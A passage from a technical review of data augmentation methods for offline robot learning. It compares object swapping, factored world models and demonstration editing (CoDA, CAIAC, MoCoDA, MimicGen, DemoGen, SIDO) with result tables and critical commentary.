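The increase from 0.30 to 0.52 is larger than it looks if N is ten, the number of kitchen items besides the arm. There are then 1,024 coarse configurations, and 1,000 samples drawn uniformly and independently would cover only about 62% of them. However, two groups per object is a very coarse division, so a slightly open cabinet may fall into the same group as a fully open one.

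CoDA nearly matches CAIAC on coverage, although most of the sequences it generates are physically impossible and policies trained with it did far worse. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of augmentation. Shuffling objects at random, without regard for physics, would also score well.

### What the method needs besides the recordings

Armengol Urpí and colleagues present CAIAC as needing no additional interaction with the environment. The swaps themselves need none, because they only rearrange recorded states, but the experiments relied on interaction in two other ways.

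The influence network has to predict what 64 random actions would do, but people demonstrating kitchen tasks rarely move at random. For the kitchen, the researchers therefore had the simulated robot take random actions and added the data to the network's training set. In the controlled experiment, they added as much data as the original dataset contained. They also trained the transformers in CoDA and CoDA-action on the added data to keep the comparison fair. In the cube datasets, 50% to 70% of the episodes were already random.

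Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, show why expert recordings are a poor source for this purpose. They score a model by how much its predictions improve when it knows the action, and prove that this score cannot exceed

I(A; S′ | S),

the mutual information between action and next state, given the current state. This is causal action influence averaged over states and applied to the whole scene. If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, the action adds no information and the limit is zero. More recordings of the same kind do not raise it. A network may still extrapolate correctly to other actions, but the recordings cannot confirm that it does. *WhatIf* makes the same point about predicting the effects of alternative actions.

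Random movements may not be the best remedy in harder tasks. Bateman and colleagues trained video models on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Adding random episodes to 3,000 expert ones did not steadily improve predictions of the robot's own movement. When they instead added 500 episodes that the robot had collected specifically to reveal the effects of its actions, the model matched one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

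The gains for the block, which matter more for a method like CAIAC, were less consistent. In a longer test, the model's recall of the block's pixels rose from 0.322 to 0.403 on runs by a weak policy, about the same as with 300,000 expert episodes (0.400). On runs that pushed the block away from its target, recall rose only from 0.190 to 0.201, compared with 0.282 for the expert episodes.

Setting CAIAC's thresholds also required trials in the environment. For each method, the researchers trained ten influence networks, tried a range of thresholds with three policy training runs per network, and kept the threshold with the best average performance on the task. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot it would require many trials, which might be impossible where exploration is dangerous. The influence estimates were consistent across networks in the two-cube task,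 so a small set of moments labelled as contact or no contact might be enough to set the threshold there, but the researchers did not test this.

### Detecting interactions between objects

CAIAC's central assumption rules out scenes in which objects regularly affect one another. To swap parts of such scenes safely, a program has to detect which objects affect which others, and newer methods do this better than the attention weights that CoDA used.

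Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, explain why attention weights are unreliable. A transformer can use information from an object as long as its weight is above zero, so the true cause need not have the largest weight. The model also isn't penalized for giving some weight to irrelevant objects. Any threshold on the weights may therefore miss real influences and include false ones.

Their model replaces the weights with connections that are either open or closed. Training reduces the number of paths through the model's layers by which information can travel from one object to another, as long as the predictions stay about as accurate as those of a fully connected model. The table shows the average number of arrows that each method got wrong per graph.

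| Setting | SPARTAN | Attention with a threshold | One fixed graph for all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with altered rules | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| Simulated balls, ladders and cannons | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Recorded road traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | not applicable |

The comparison favours the attention method, because Lei and colleagues chose its threshold using the correct graphs. The traffic figures are less certain, because the "correct" graphs there are people's judgements about which vehicles matter. A distance rule like the one for the cubes can also fail in traffic, since a car far ahead in the same lane may matter more to a driver than a nearby car in the opposite lane.

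*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to predict each object's next state with any chosen set of other objects hidden. If hiding one object makes the network assign a much lower probability to another object's observed movement, the method records an interaction between them.

Ideally, the training data include scenes in which some objects are absent. Where they do not, as in the kitchen, the program finds moments when an object's next state can be predicted from its current state alone. It treats the object as unaffected by anything else at those moments and randomly hides other objects in those examples. This works for a puck that glides freely, but it could fail for a cup that another object is holding still.

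The researchers compared the results with actual contacts in several simulators. Half of the test cases contained an interaction, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Setting | Null test | Attention weights | Gradients of a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Kitchen | 7.2% | 21.8% | 34.6% |
| Robot pushing a block | 5.1% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| Robot air hockey | 11.3% | 39.8% | 47.5% |
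| Six colliding shapes | 7.4% | 18.4% | 24.0% |

These error rates combine harmless false alarms with missed interactions that can create impossible transitions, so they do not show how safe the test would be for swapping. Interactions are also far rarer in ordinary data than in this test. In many of the simulated tasks, they occur in 0.01% to 0.5% of steps, so the researchers had to show the network these steps more often during training.

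They used the detected interactions to select goals for reinforcement learning, not to create swapped data. A program that treats a later state as the goal of earlier actions can credit a robot for a block that never moved. Keeping only the recordings in which the robot influenced the block made learning up to four times as efficient. Lei and colleagues did not use their graphs for swapping either, so neither set of experiments shows how much a policy trained on swapped recordings would improve with better detection.

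The most direct extension of CAIAC would be to apply its own measure to pairs of objects. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes such a test, which compares predictions of object j's next state with and without the current state of object i:

log p(sⱼ′ | s, a) − log p(sⱼ′ | s without sᵢ, a).

The average of this difference is also a mutual information. Computing it for the eleven kitchen entities would take 110 comparisons, which would replace CAIAC's assumption that all of these influences are absent.

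Another approach changes the training task so that the network cannot ignore interactions between objects. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides whole objects during training, and the network has to infer them from the others. This improved its answers to questions about what would have happened in a different scene, but better answers alone are not enough to identify which objects are safe to swap.

The model in *WhatIf* builds a separate graph for each action and compares the graph for the recorded action with the graph for an alternative. If an object has no incoming influence in either graph, the model keeps the object's observed next state exactly, much as CAIAC copies a recorded state. The paper describes experiments to test this on scenes with new numbers and arrangements of objects, but does not yet report results.

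## Predicting what happens in new combinations

Swapping reuses outcomes that somebody recorded, and it only works for groups of objects that have no effect on one another. Suppose a robot holds a long hook that it can use to move either of two boxes. If the program assumes that the hook can always affect both boxes, then the hook, the boxes and the action form a single group, and CoDA has nothing to swap. MoCoDA, the follow-up method by Pitis and colleagues, predicts outcomes instead of copying them:

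1. It invents a state and an action.
2. A dynamics model trained on the recordings predicts the next state.
3. A program adds the reward for the task, and an offline reinforcement learning method trains a policy on the result, usually together with the recordings.

CoDA is the special case in which step 1 swaps groups between recordings and step 2 looks up what happened to them.

### Models made of separate mechanisms

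An ordinary network that predicts the whole next state from the whole current state can be wrong in any configuration missing from its training data. A *factored* dynamics model instead has a separate predictor, or mechanism, for each part of the scene. A mechanism's inputs, called its *parents*, are only the things that influence that part. While the two boxes are apart, each box's next position depends only on the hook, the action and the box itself. Because the boxes share the hook and the action as parents, swapping is ruled out, but the model can still predict where each box will go.

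Suppose the recordings show each box at the left edge of the table, but only while the other is in the middle. In a new scene, both boxes are at the left edge, 10 cm apart. The mechanism for box 1 does not receive the position of box 2, so its input is the same as in a recorded scene. The same is true for box 2, so the model can predict both correctly even though the recordings don't include this combination. The model is *locally* factored if the parents change from one region of states to another. For example, each box becomes a parent of the other when they touch.

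Pitis and colleagues prove how much data such a model needs when there are finitely many states and actions. Let k be the number of mechanisms, |cᵢ| the number of possible next states of part i, and n the number of recorded examples for each setting of a mechanism's parents. If

n ≥ c k² |cᵢ| log(|S||A| / δ) / ε²

for some constant c, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted distribution of next states is within ε of the true one for every state and action. The proof bounds the error of each mechanism by ε/k, which is where k² comes from, and adds up the k errors. With m regions of equal size, the total number of examples is

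N ≥ c m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k) · log(|S||A| / δ) / ε²,

compared with

N ≥ c |S|²|A| · log(|S||A| / δ) / ε²

for a model of the whole state.

The k-th root greatly reduces the number of examples needed. If six objects each have ten possible places and two possible commands, then |S| = 10⁶ and |A| = 2⁶ = 64. If the objects also never interact (m = 1), the formula for the whole state gives 6.4 × 10¹³, leaving out the constant, the logarithm and ε, while the factored one gives 36 × 200 = 7,200. In large scenes, the factored model needs far fewer examples than there are state-action pairs, so it must be right about pairs missing from its training data.

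The number of regions can reduce this advantage because it may grow exponentially with the number of objects. Pitis and colleagues count k · 2ᵏ possible graphs for k objects, or 384 for six, and conclude that the advantage remains exponential. But k · 2ᵏ is the number of ways to pick one object and a set of parents for it. A graph specifies a set of parents for every object, so there are 2^(k²) graphs, or about 69 billion for six objects, and the worst case is less favourable than they suggest. Real scenes usually have far fewer regions. If at most one pair of the six objects can touch at a time, there are 16 regions, which multiplies the number of examples in the formula by about six.

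The theorem also assumes that the learner is given the regions and their graphs. It further assumes that the examples are spread evenly over the settings of the parents, which is rarely true of demonstrations.

### Which states are safe to invent

An invented state and action are safe under much the same condition that Kong and colleagues give for mechanisms with few inputs. The recordings must contain enough examples of each part's parents together, but examples for different parts can come from different recordings.

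| Invented scene | What the recordings must contain |
|---|---|
| Both boxes at the left edge, 10 cm apart | each box there with the hook in this position and this action |
| Box 1 at the left edge, hook in a new position | nothing suitable, so the scene is unsafe |
| The two boxes touching | a similar contact, with the hook in this position and this action |

Swapping could not produce a scene with the microwave and the sliding cabinet both half open. No recording shows the arm at the microwave with the cabinet half open, so MoCoDA cannot safely generate that scene either.

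Many distributions of invented states pass the test. MoCoDA uses the one that keeps the recorded frequencies of each parent set and is otherwise as random as possible. If the parent sets don't overlap, the program draws each one independently. For the hook, it can draw a hook position, an action and a place for box 1, then a place for box 2 that fits the same hook position and action. It draws from *Gaussian mixtures*, which are sums of bell curves, fitted to the recordings.

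The program should discard any draw that lands in a region with a different graph, such as one where the boxes touch. Pitis and colleagues skipped this check in their experiments. Some of their invented scenes contained overlapping boxes. Most of these scenes could never arise in practice, and the policies still did well.

### Rare states become rarer in combination

Keeping the recorded frequencies has a drawback. Suppose each of six objects is in its usual place in 90% of the recorded moments and out of place in the other 10%. If a program draws the objects independently, the number out of place varies as follows:

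| Objects out of place | Share of invented scenes | Share if all 64 arrangements are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 35% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.6% |

A scene with all six objects out of place occurs once in a million draws, so a set of 200,000 invented scenes probably contains none. The model may still predict what happens in such a scene well, because the recordings include many examples of each object out of place.

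One way to even out the shares is to draw scenes as before and discard most of the common ones. With six objects, this keeps only one draw in 15,625, because every arrangement has to become as rare as the rarest. A more efficient way is to change each object's odds before combining the objects, here to 50% in place and 50% out of place. Pitis and colleagues describe doing the equivalent for their Gaussian mixtures by changing the weights of the individual bell curves.

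Reweighting gives the model no new information. If only 20 recorded moments show a cup out of place, the model still has to learn how a misplaced cup behaves from those 20, however often they appear in the generated data. Spreading the data evenly can also waste training on scenes irrelevant to the task. A third version of the method, MoCoDA-P, therefore favours scenes that matter for a particular task, but this requires someone to identify those scenes.

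### Why the policy needs the invented data

Pitis and colleagues argue that a factored policy usually fails on unseen combinations, even when a factored model can predict what happens in them from the recordings alone. Their reason is that a policy depends on the long-run value of a state, while the model predicts only one step.

Suppose a red ball is rolling towards a pocket and will reach it in 30 steps if nothing hits it, earning a reward of 1. A blue ball may cross its path at step 15. Over the next step, the two balls move independently. But with a discount factor of 0.98, the current state is worth 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 if the path stays clear and 0 if the blue ball knocks the red one away. The value therefore depends on both balls' positions together, even though the reward depends only on the red ball.

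Such dependence can spread quickly. If each object's next state depends on itself and one other object, its state after t steps can depend on up to 2ᵗ objects, so three steps can be enough to link all six objects in a scene. Pitis and colleagues call this only a hypothesis about complex natural systems, and the kitchen is largely an exception.

MoCoDA deals with the problem by training the policy on the new combinations. The learner can then work backwards from the collision through the invented transitions and lower the value of the states that lead to it. This requires invented data along the whole path, including the collision, which the model can predict only if the recordings contain similar collisions.

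The method also fits well with offline reinforcement learning methods that keep a policy close to its data. Pitis and colleagues apply that restriction to the enlarged dataset, which lets the policy enter new configurations where the model should be accurate but still discourages it from entering any others.

### Crossing a square and sweeping two boxes

In the first test, an agent moves around a square by choosing a horizontal and a vertical step. Each step changes only its own coordinate, except in the top right quarter, where each step affects both. The 40,000 recorded transitions run from left to right or from bottom to top and leave the centre of the square empty. The task is to get from the bottom left to the top right, and the direct route crosses the centre.

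Pitis and colleagues trained three kinds of model. The globally factored model treats the coordinates as independent everywhere, although they are dependent in the top right quarter. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Recorded data | New combinations | New combinations, reweighted | Random states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfactored | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 4.40 |
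| Globally factored | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 3.17 |
| Locally factored | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 2.03 |

The unfactored model is the best of the three on recorded data and the worst on new combinations, where its error is almost seven times as high. Someone who chose a model by its error on held-out recordings would therefore pick the worst one for new combinations. All three models do badly on random states and actions, which include parent values missing from the recordings, so a factored model is not accurate everywhere.

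The invented data also improved the policies. The agent learned with TD3-BC, an offline method that combines reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning. It needed 40.0 steps on average after training on the recordings alone, and 21.0 with MoCoDA. Swapping did almost as well, at 21.4 steps, because the parent sets overlap only in one quarter of the square. Even random invented states reduced the average to 26.1, so much of the gain came from having any data in the centre.

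The second test is the task with the hook and two boxes. One million recorded transitions show an expert sweeping exactly one box to one side of the table and leaving the other in the middle. The robot then has to sweep both boxes to the same side. The table gives success rates in per cent for TD3-BC and BCQ, another offline method.

| Training data | TD3-BC | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.7 | 2.0 |
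| With invented data | 38.7 | 20.7 |
| With invented data, reweighted | 84.0 | 64.7 |
| With invented data, unfactored model | 29.3 | 14.0 |
| With invented data, reweighted, unfactored model | 26.0 | 15.3 |

Reweighting more than doubled the success rate with the factored model but made little difference with the unfactored one. One would expect this if the unfactored model is wrong about the scenes that reweighting makes more common.

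The 84% is strong evidence that correct structure is valuable, but the researchers gave the method a lot of help. They wrote the graph's rule by hand, treating the boxes as independent whenever they were more than 5 cm apart. They also knew the target task when they reweighted the data, so they kept only scenes with the boxes fairly close together and spread these evenly over the table. The results come from three training runs, and two other learning methods failed with every dataset.

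### Rollouts that start from recorded states

Researchers used learned models to create training data long before MoCoDA. The usual method is to start from a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, predict the next state, and repeat for a few steps. This sequence is called a *rollout*. It stays near the recordings at first and becomes less reliable with each step, because each prediction builds on the previous one. If no recording shows the cabinet open and everything else untouched, a short rollout will hardly ever reach that scene.

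Rollouts of five random steps did not fill the centre of the square. They also included actions that the models had never learned to predict, and even the locally factored model had an error of 1.47 on them, more than four times its error on MoCoDA's new combinations.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues compared CAIAC, their swapping method, with model rollouts on two of the cube tasks described earlier. For the rollouts, they used a version of MBPO, the model-based method from the Pong experiment, with an unfactored model. They also tried combining the two approaches by training the model on both recorded and swapped data before producing rollouts.

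| | Four cubes, always aligned in training | Two cubes, few recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Best | CAIAC | rollouts |
| Second | combination | combination |
| Third | rollouts | CAIAC |

Rollouts that begin with aligned cubes rarely break the alignment, so they keep the spurious correlation. The two-cube recordings had too few examples but no such correlation, and the model was accurate enough there to generate more. Combining swaps with rollouts never performed best, perhaps because a few physically impossible swaps introduced errors into the model, which the rollouts then magnified. Neither task included a factored model like MoCoDA's, so the comparison does not show whether swapping or factored prediction is better.

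Because the model will make errors, a newer approach makes it deliberately pessimistic. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the estimated chance of reaching a goal is meant to be a lower bound on the true chance, and the policy must also stay close to the demonstrated actions. This guards against overestimating the chance of success, but it cannot supply movements missing from the demonstrations.

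### Inferring hidden conditions

The word "counterfactual" has a looser meaning in MoCoDA's full name than it usually has in the theory of causation. Suppose a robot pushes a box and it slides 12 cm, although such pushes usually move it 10 cm. MoCoDA would sample a completely new transition, in which the box slides about 10 cm. A strict counterfactual is what would have happened on that same occasion if the push had been different. Working it out requires inferring the hidden condition that made the box slide further, such as a smooth floor, and keeping that condition fixed while changing the push.

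OILCA, a method by Sun, He and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, follows this procedure to produce more expert data. It is meant for datasets with a few expert recordings and many others of unknown quality. For each new example, it

1. takes an expert transition and infers a hidden variable u that helped to determine the outcome,
2. takes a state and action from the other recordings,
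3. predicts the next state that would follow with the same u, and
4. asks a policy trained on the original expert data for an action in that state.

The predicted state and the chosen action then join the expert data.

A network could describe the hidden conditions in many equally good ways. To narrow these down, OILCA needs an additional observed variable, such as a label for the conditions of each recording. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the network then recovers the hidden variables, though not their order or scale.

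The fourth step is the weak point for unseen combinations, because the policy that supplies the actions has the same gaps as the expert data. Sun and colleagues allow for errors in these actions. If the policy is wrong with probability κ, the required number of examples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2κ)², which is 4 times as many as with no errors for κ = 0.25 and 25 times as many for κ = 0.4. But this assumes that the errors are random and average out. A policy that always reaches for the kettle when the cabinet is closed will mislabel every such scene in the same way, so more examples won't correct the error.

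They also overstate the number of new examples. They write that running the method m times on n expert examples yields nᵐ new ones, but if each run produces one new example from each original, the total is nm. With 1,000 examples and three runs, the total would be 3,000 rather than a billion.

OILCA nevertheless did better than six other imitation methods on all nine tasks in CausalWorld, a simulated benchmark in which a robot moves blocks. Its average return was 405 in the pushing task, compared with 298 for the next best method, and 2,618 in a task with stacked blocks, compared with 1,597. Each dataset had 600 recordings, of which only 11 to 15 counted as expert. The colour and friction of the stage and the friction of the floor varied across the recordings, while everything else stayed at its default. The results therefore support the method for changes in the surroundings but provide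 little evidence about new combinations of objects.

### World models as a source of training data

Recent work uses much larger dynamics models, usually called *world models*, many of which predict camera images. Some divide the scene into objects. The model in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* predicts each object's next state as the sum of one term for the object alone and one term for each object currently acting on it. If the effects do add in this way, the model can predict how a new group of objects will interact from pairs it has already seen.

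Its policy succeeded in 70% of trials on new combinations in the LIBERO benchmark. The success rate fell to 52% when the researchers made every object interact with every other at all times, and to 42% when they removed the part of the policy that plans a sequence of interactions. The method therefore needed a suitable policy as well as a good model. The policy also learned by practising in the environment, which a fixed dataset does not allow.

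Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, found a wider gap between prediction and control. They used seven of the nine combinations of three shapes and three colours to train a model that discovers objects in images. Its predictions were almost as good for the two missing combinations (image error 0.118) as for the others (0.110). DreamerV3, a world model that does not divide scenes into objects, also scored 0.118 on the missing combinations, so dividing scenes into objects gave no advantage there.

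In a separate test with a single cube, policies trained with the object-based model learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and did worse than DreamerV3. The model's description of the cube began to change up to ten frames before the robot arm touched it, and Ferraro and colleagues suspect that these changes disrupted the policy. They ran each experiment only twice, but the result suggests that picture quality is a poor test of a world model, since contact takes up little of a video but determines whether a grasp succeeds.

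*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (Pham, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of generated data for unseen combinations. It uses 64 simulated tasks, each combining one of four objects, one of four obstacles and one of four goals. The researchers trained a diffusion model on expert data from 14 of the tasks. The model had a separate encoder for each object, obstacle and goal, and learned from the data how they affect one another. For each remaining task, it generated about a million transitions, including the actions, and an offline learning algorithm used them to train a policy.

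The researchers then ran each policy in the simulator. If it succeeded often enough (at first, in more than 80% of runs), they added the generated data for that task to the model's training set and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, the average success rate on 32 unseen tasks had risen by 22 percentage points to 55%. Models without separate encoders for each element did worse. The 55% figure somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers kept the best policy for each task from many short tests.

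In the first round, generating data had no clear advantage over training a policy with a similar structure directly on the 14 tasks, which worked about as well on the unseen ones. The generated data gave better results only after the simulator had been used to identify which of it was useful, and by the researchers' count this took about 20,000 steps per task. That is few compared with ordinary practice, since a reinforcement learning method given the same expert data and 100,000 steps on each new task almost never succeeded. But no such steps are possible with only a fixed dataset, and Pham and colleagues suggest looking for a test of data quality that does not need them.

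In *Ctrl-World* (2025), the large policy π0.5 attempted each task 400 times inside a world model that generates video. People picked out the 25 to 50 attempts that looked successful, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on those. Its success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4% without any new real recordings. The method only works if the policy already succeeds at the task some of the time inside the world model.

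Other systems change the scene or have a person choose the movements. *RoboDream* (2026) turns a single trajectory into videos with different objects, backgrounds or tasks, including objects and scenes absent from its training data. *GeniWorld* (2026) starts from edited images of a scene and lets people steer the robot inside the world model. For each task, its developers combined 25 real demonstrations with 65 generated recordings that had new object positions and 65 that had other changes to the scene. Because a person reacts to each generated scene, the actions can suit the new arrangement, whereas copied actions may not. The world model still predicts the outcome of each movement.

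## Editing whole demonstrations

A program can also fit recorded movements to a new scene by itself. It changes one feature of a demonstration, such as where a cup stands, and works out how the movements have to change with it. Swapping keeps the recorded action, so it is only suitable for objects that the action does not depend on. Editing can change the very object that the robot is about to grasp. The methods differ in what they hold fixed:

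| What the program changes | What it holds fixed | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Where an object stands | the gripper's position relative to the object | positions of several objects |
| How an object moves | the same relative position, a moment later | arm positions with moving objects |
| The camera image | the actions and the layout of the task objects | appearances with layouts |
| The instruction | the scene | instructions with scenes |

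### Moving a cup and its grasp together

Suppose a gripper goes to a point 10 cm to the left of a cup, moves right and grasps it. A program then moves the cup 10 cm further back. The grasp still works if the gripper again approaches from 10 cm to the left of the cup.

| | Cup | Arm starts | Grasp begins | Gripper closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | (40, 20) | (0, 0) | (30, 20) | (40, 20) |
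| Cup 10 cm further back | (40, 30) | (0, 0) | (30, 30) | (40, 30) |
| The same, with the cup turned by 90° | (40, 30) | (0, 0) | (40, 20) | (40, 30) |

The program shifts only the part of the recording near the cup. If the cup moves from o to o′ and turns by a rotation R, each gripper position p in that part becomes

p′ = o′ + R(p − o),

and the gripper turns by R as well. The arm still starts from its usual pose, so the program needs a new path from (0, 0) to the point where the grasp begins.

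If the robot then puts the cup on a saucer, that part of the recording moves with the saucer. With ten possible places for each object, one recording can become up to 100 demonstrations with different layouts. This kind of edit can also put the cup where no recording shows it, which swapping cannot do, so it widens the marginal support as well as the joint support.

This kind of editing assumes that each stage of the task depends on only one object, but a bottle may block the new path, or a wall next to the cup may leave no room for the fingers. The arm may also be unable to reach the new place at the angle the grasp requires.

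### Trying each edit and keeping the successes

*MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator to catch such failures. The program places the objects at random, picks a human demonstration, shifts each stage to its object's new position and joins the stages with straight lines. It then runs the edited movements and keeps the attempt only if the robot completes the task. For most tasks, the researchers started with 10 human demonstrations and continued until they had 1,000 successful edited ones.

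In a threading task, behaviour cloning succeeded in 19.3% of trials when trained on the human demonstrations and 98.0% when trained on the edited ones. The tripod was in the same place in every human demonstration. When the positions of both the tripod and the needle varied, a policy trained on edited demonstrations for those layouts still succeeded in 60.7% of trials. Some of the gain comes from the hundredfold increase in demonstrations, but 200 edited demonstrations made from 10 human ones were usually about as useful as 200 human ones.

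The filter is essential when edits often fail. In one gear assembly task, only 8.2% of the edited attempts succeeded, so the program needed about 12,000 attempts to collect 1,000 successes. Without the filter, the training data would have contained about eleven failed attempts for each successful one. A policy trained on the 1,000 successes completed the task in 76% of trials. The program also doesn't need to model contact, clutter or reach, because the simulator shows whether an attempt worked.

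But the filter can skew the data. In the gear task, more than 850 of the 1,000 successes came from three human demonstrations. Layouts can become unbalanced in the same way. If the program tries edits equally often in open space and beside an obstacle, but they work 90% of the time in open space and 10% of the time beside the obstacle, it keeps nine times as many examples of open space.

On a real robot, the filter is slow and needs people to reset the scene. When Mandlekar and colleagues tried it, 82.3% of the edited attempts succeeded at stacking blocks and 52.1% at loading a coffee machine. Policies trained on the successful attempts had success rates of only 36% and 14%. One likely reason is that the robot moved more slowly between stages for safety, and these slower movements are hard to imitate. Similarly slow movements lowered the success rate of one simulated stacking policy from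 99.3% to 68.7%. The type of policy also mattered, since a diffusion policy trained on the same real stacking data reached 76%.

In *DemoGen*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) note that MimicGen's successors also run every edited demonstration. One of them, DexMimicGen, extends the method to robots with two arms and dexterous hands. All of these methods need an environment to act in, so a learner that has only a fixed dataset cannot use them.

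### Shifts and swaps together

RoCoDA, the method of Ameperosa and colleagues, combines MimicGen's shifts with CoDA's swaps. It divides each recording into phases wherever the gripper opens or closes. It swaps objects only between recordings in the same phase, so the swapped objects stay consistent with how far the task has progressed.

RoCoDA also discards edited stages that fail and uses a simulator to render the new scenes, so it too needs an environment. The table shows the success rates (%) of policies trained with different parts of the method, averaged over three training runs.

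| Training data | Stacking three blocks | Assembling three pieces | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MimicGen | 57.0 | 9.3 | 44.3 |
| RoCoDA, shifts only | 58.7 | 11.3 | 45.0 |
| RoCoDA, shifts and swaps | 69.3 | 13.7 | 47.0 |
| RoCoDA, with image changes too | 71.3 | 15.7 | 49.3 |

Shifts account for most of the improvement. Swaps add 10.6 percentage points in the stacking task but only about two in the others, which is close to the variation between training runs. Swaps also helped more with less data in a separate stacking test, raising the success rate from 10% to 30% with 200 demonstrations but only from 63% to 70% with 1,000.

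In another task, a robot had to put a bottle of tomato sauce in a basket. MimicGen's policy succeeded in 99% of trials, even with unfamiliar objects nearby, so RoCoDA had almost no room to improve on it. A policy trained with CoDA succeeded in only 10.7% of trials in familiar scenes, compared with 76.3% for one trained without augmentation.

Swapping unexpectedly helped the policy recover from missed grasps. In the stacking recordings, the gripper never closed completely because there was always a block between its fingers. When an ordinary policy missed the block, the gripper closed completely, and the policy got stuck in this unfamiliar state. RoCoDA's policy reopened the gripper and tried again. Ameperosa and colleagues suggest that it recovered because the program can vary the gripper's opening, which is independent of everything else while the arm moves freely.

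The rule for dividing recordings into phases suits tasks that consist of grasping and releasing. If a robot pushes a drawer shut with its gripper already closed, nothing marks the moment of contact, and a program using this rule could treat the drawer as independent while the robot is moving it.

### Editing recorded 3D scenes

DemoGen makes demonstrations for real robots without running each one. It works with *point clouds*, sets of 3D points that a depth camera measures on visible surfaces. From a single human demonstration, the program makes a new one as follows:

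1. It finds the points that belong to each object in the first frame.
2. It divides the recording into stages near an object and stages in free space.
3. It chooses new places for the objects, shifts the stages near them to match, and plans new paths in between.
4. It moves the points of each object to its new place. While the robot handles an object, the object's points move with the gripper.

This takes about 0.01 seconds per demonstration. Xue and colleagues estimate that one MimicGen attempt on a real robot takes 2.1 minutes, including the time to reset the objects. Their whole dataset would therefore take about 84 hours with MimicGen, compared with 22 seconds with their method.

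On eight real tasks, DemoGen raised the average success rate from 11.0% to 74.6%. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Layouts tested | Without edited data | With edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a fried egg with a spatula | 10 | 10.0% | 88.0% |
| Putting a flower in a vase | 16 | 6.3% | 82.5% |
| Touching a cube with a drill | 9 | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Pouring from a kettle into a coffee filter | 9 | 11.1% | 40.0% |

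Without edited data, the success rates were 1/10, 1/16 and 1/9, which is what a policy would score if it always succeeded in one layout and failed in all the others. In the flower task, the flower and the vase each had four possible places, and editing a single human demonstration widened the joint support to all 16 combinations.

The results do not show how the policies would perform in other layouts, because the researchers generated data for exactly the layouts they tested, with variations of up to 1.5 cm in each direction. They also had the robot replay the human demonstration twice to capture more of the camera's noise, so the method used a little new interaction.

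Nothing checks whether an edited demonstration would succeed, so a failed grasp would enter the training data as a successful one. MimicGen's failure rates suggest this risk can be large. DemoGen reduces it by planning paths around obstacles and using a controller that follows the planned positions more closely.

The arm's reach also limited which layouts were possible, and the researchers found these limits by guiding the arm by hand. The robot's hand could reach a piece of plasticine in the corner nearest the robot with its wrist vertical, but it could not grasp a kettle there because that required a horizontal wrist. A program could calculate such limits from the arm's dimensions, without any new interaction.

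The edited scenes can also be wrong. A single camera captures only one side of an object. If the program moves the object across the table, the edited points still show that side, although a real camera would now capture a different side. Success rates fell as objects moved further from their recorded places, and adding more edited demonstrations eventually stopped helping. The program also has to separate the objects from one another, which is difficult in clutter.

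Unlike swapping, DemoGen can add an obstacle, using the points of a simple shape such as a box or a cone, and plan a new path around it. In one test, a robot hand had to carry a teddy bear past everyday objects that had not been in the demonstration. It avoided them in 22 of 25 trials, and when there was no obstacle it took the lower path from the original recording.

### From still objects to moving ones

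SIDO, the method in *Static In, Dynamic Out*, uses recordings of still objects to train a policy to aim for where a moving object will be. It shifts the object in a random horizontal direction and adjusts the next 16 actions so that the gripper ends up in the same position relative to the object as before.

In simulation, an object moving at 2 cm per second travels 1.6 cm during these 16 actions. The program increases the shift evenly from zero at the first action to 1.6 cm at the eighth, then applies the full shift to the remaining eight. It leaves one example in five unchanged so that the policy can still handle stationary objects.

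The program leaves the camera images unchanged and edits only the object's position, which the policy receives as a separate input. When the policy is in use, another program estimates where the object will be after the 16 actions and provides that position instead.

The table compares SIDO with a policy that receives the object's current position, with 20 trials per result.

| Test | Current position | SIDO |
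|---|---|---|
| Simulated stacking, block moving along one axis | 15% | 90% |
| Real capsule moving along one axis | 35% | 55% |
| Real capsule moving in random directions | 20% | 25% |
| Real peach on a swaying tree | 45% | 60% |
| The same peach, tree still | 90% | 75% |

The large gain in simulation is convincing, but the real-world results are less clear. The difference for random directions is one trial. With the peach, SIDO succeeded three more times when the tree moved and three fewer times when it did not.

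Recording moving objects directly did not work better. People needed 2 hours 33 minutes to record 64 demonstrations with a moving capsule, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for a still one. A policy trained on the moving recordings succeeded in only 5% of trials with random movement, perhaps because the recordings covered few directions of movement and less of the table. SIDO's random shifts cover all horizontal directions.

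SIDO's assumption fails when the arm cannot keep up. In the simulated stacking task, the success rate of its simpler version fell from 90% at 2 cm per second to 5% at 6 cm per second. A version with a learned model of how the arm follows commands reached 25% at the higher speed. Neither version checks the shifted path for obstacles, and a policy that receives only images cannot use the method as it stands.

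### Changing the camera image

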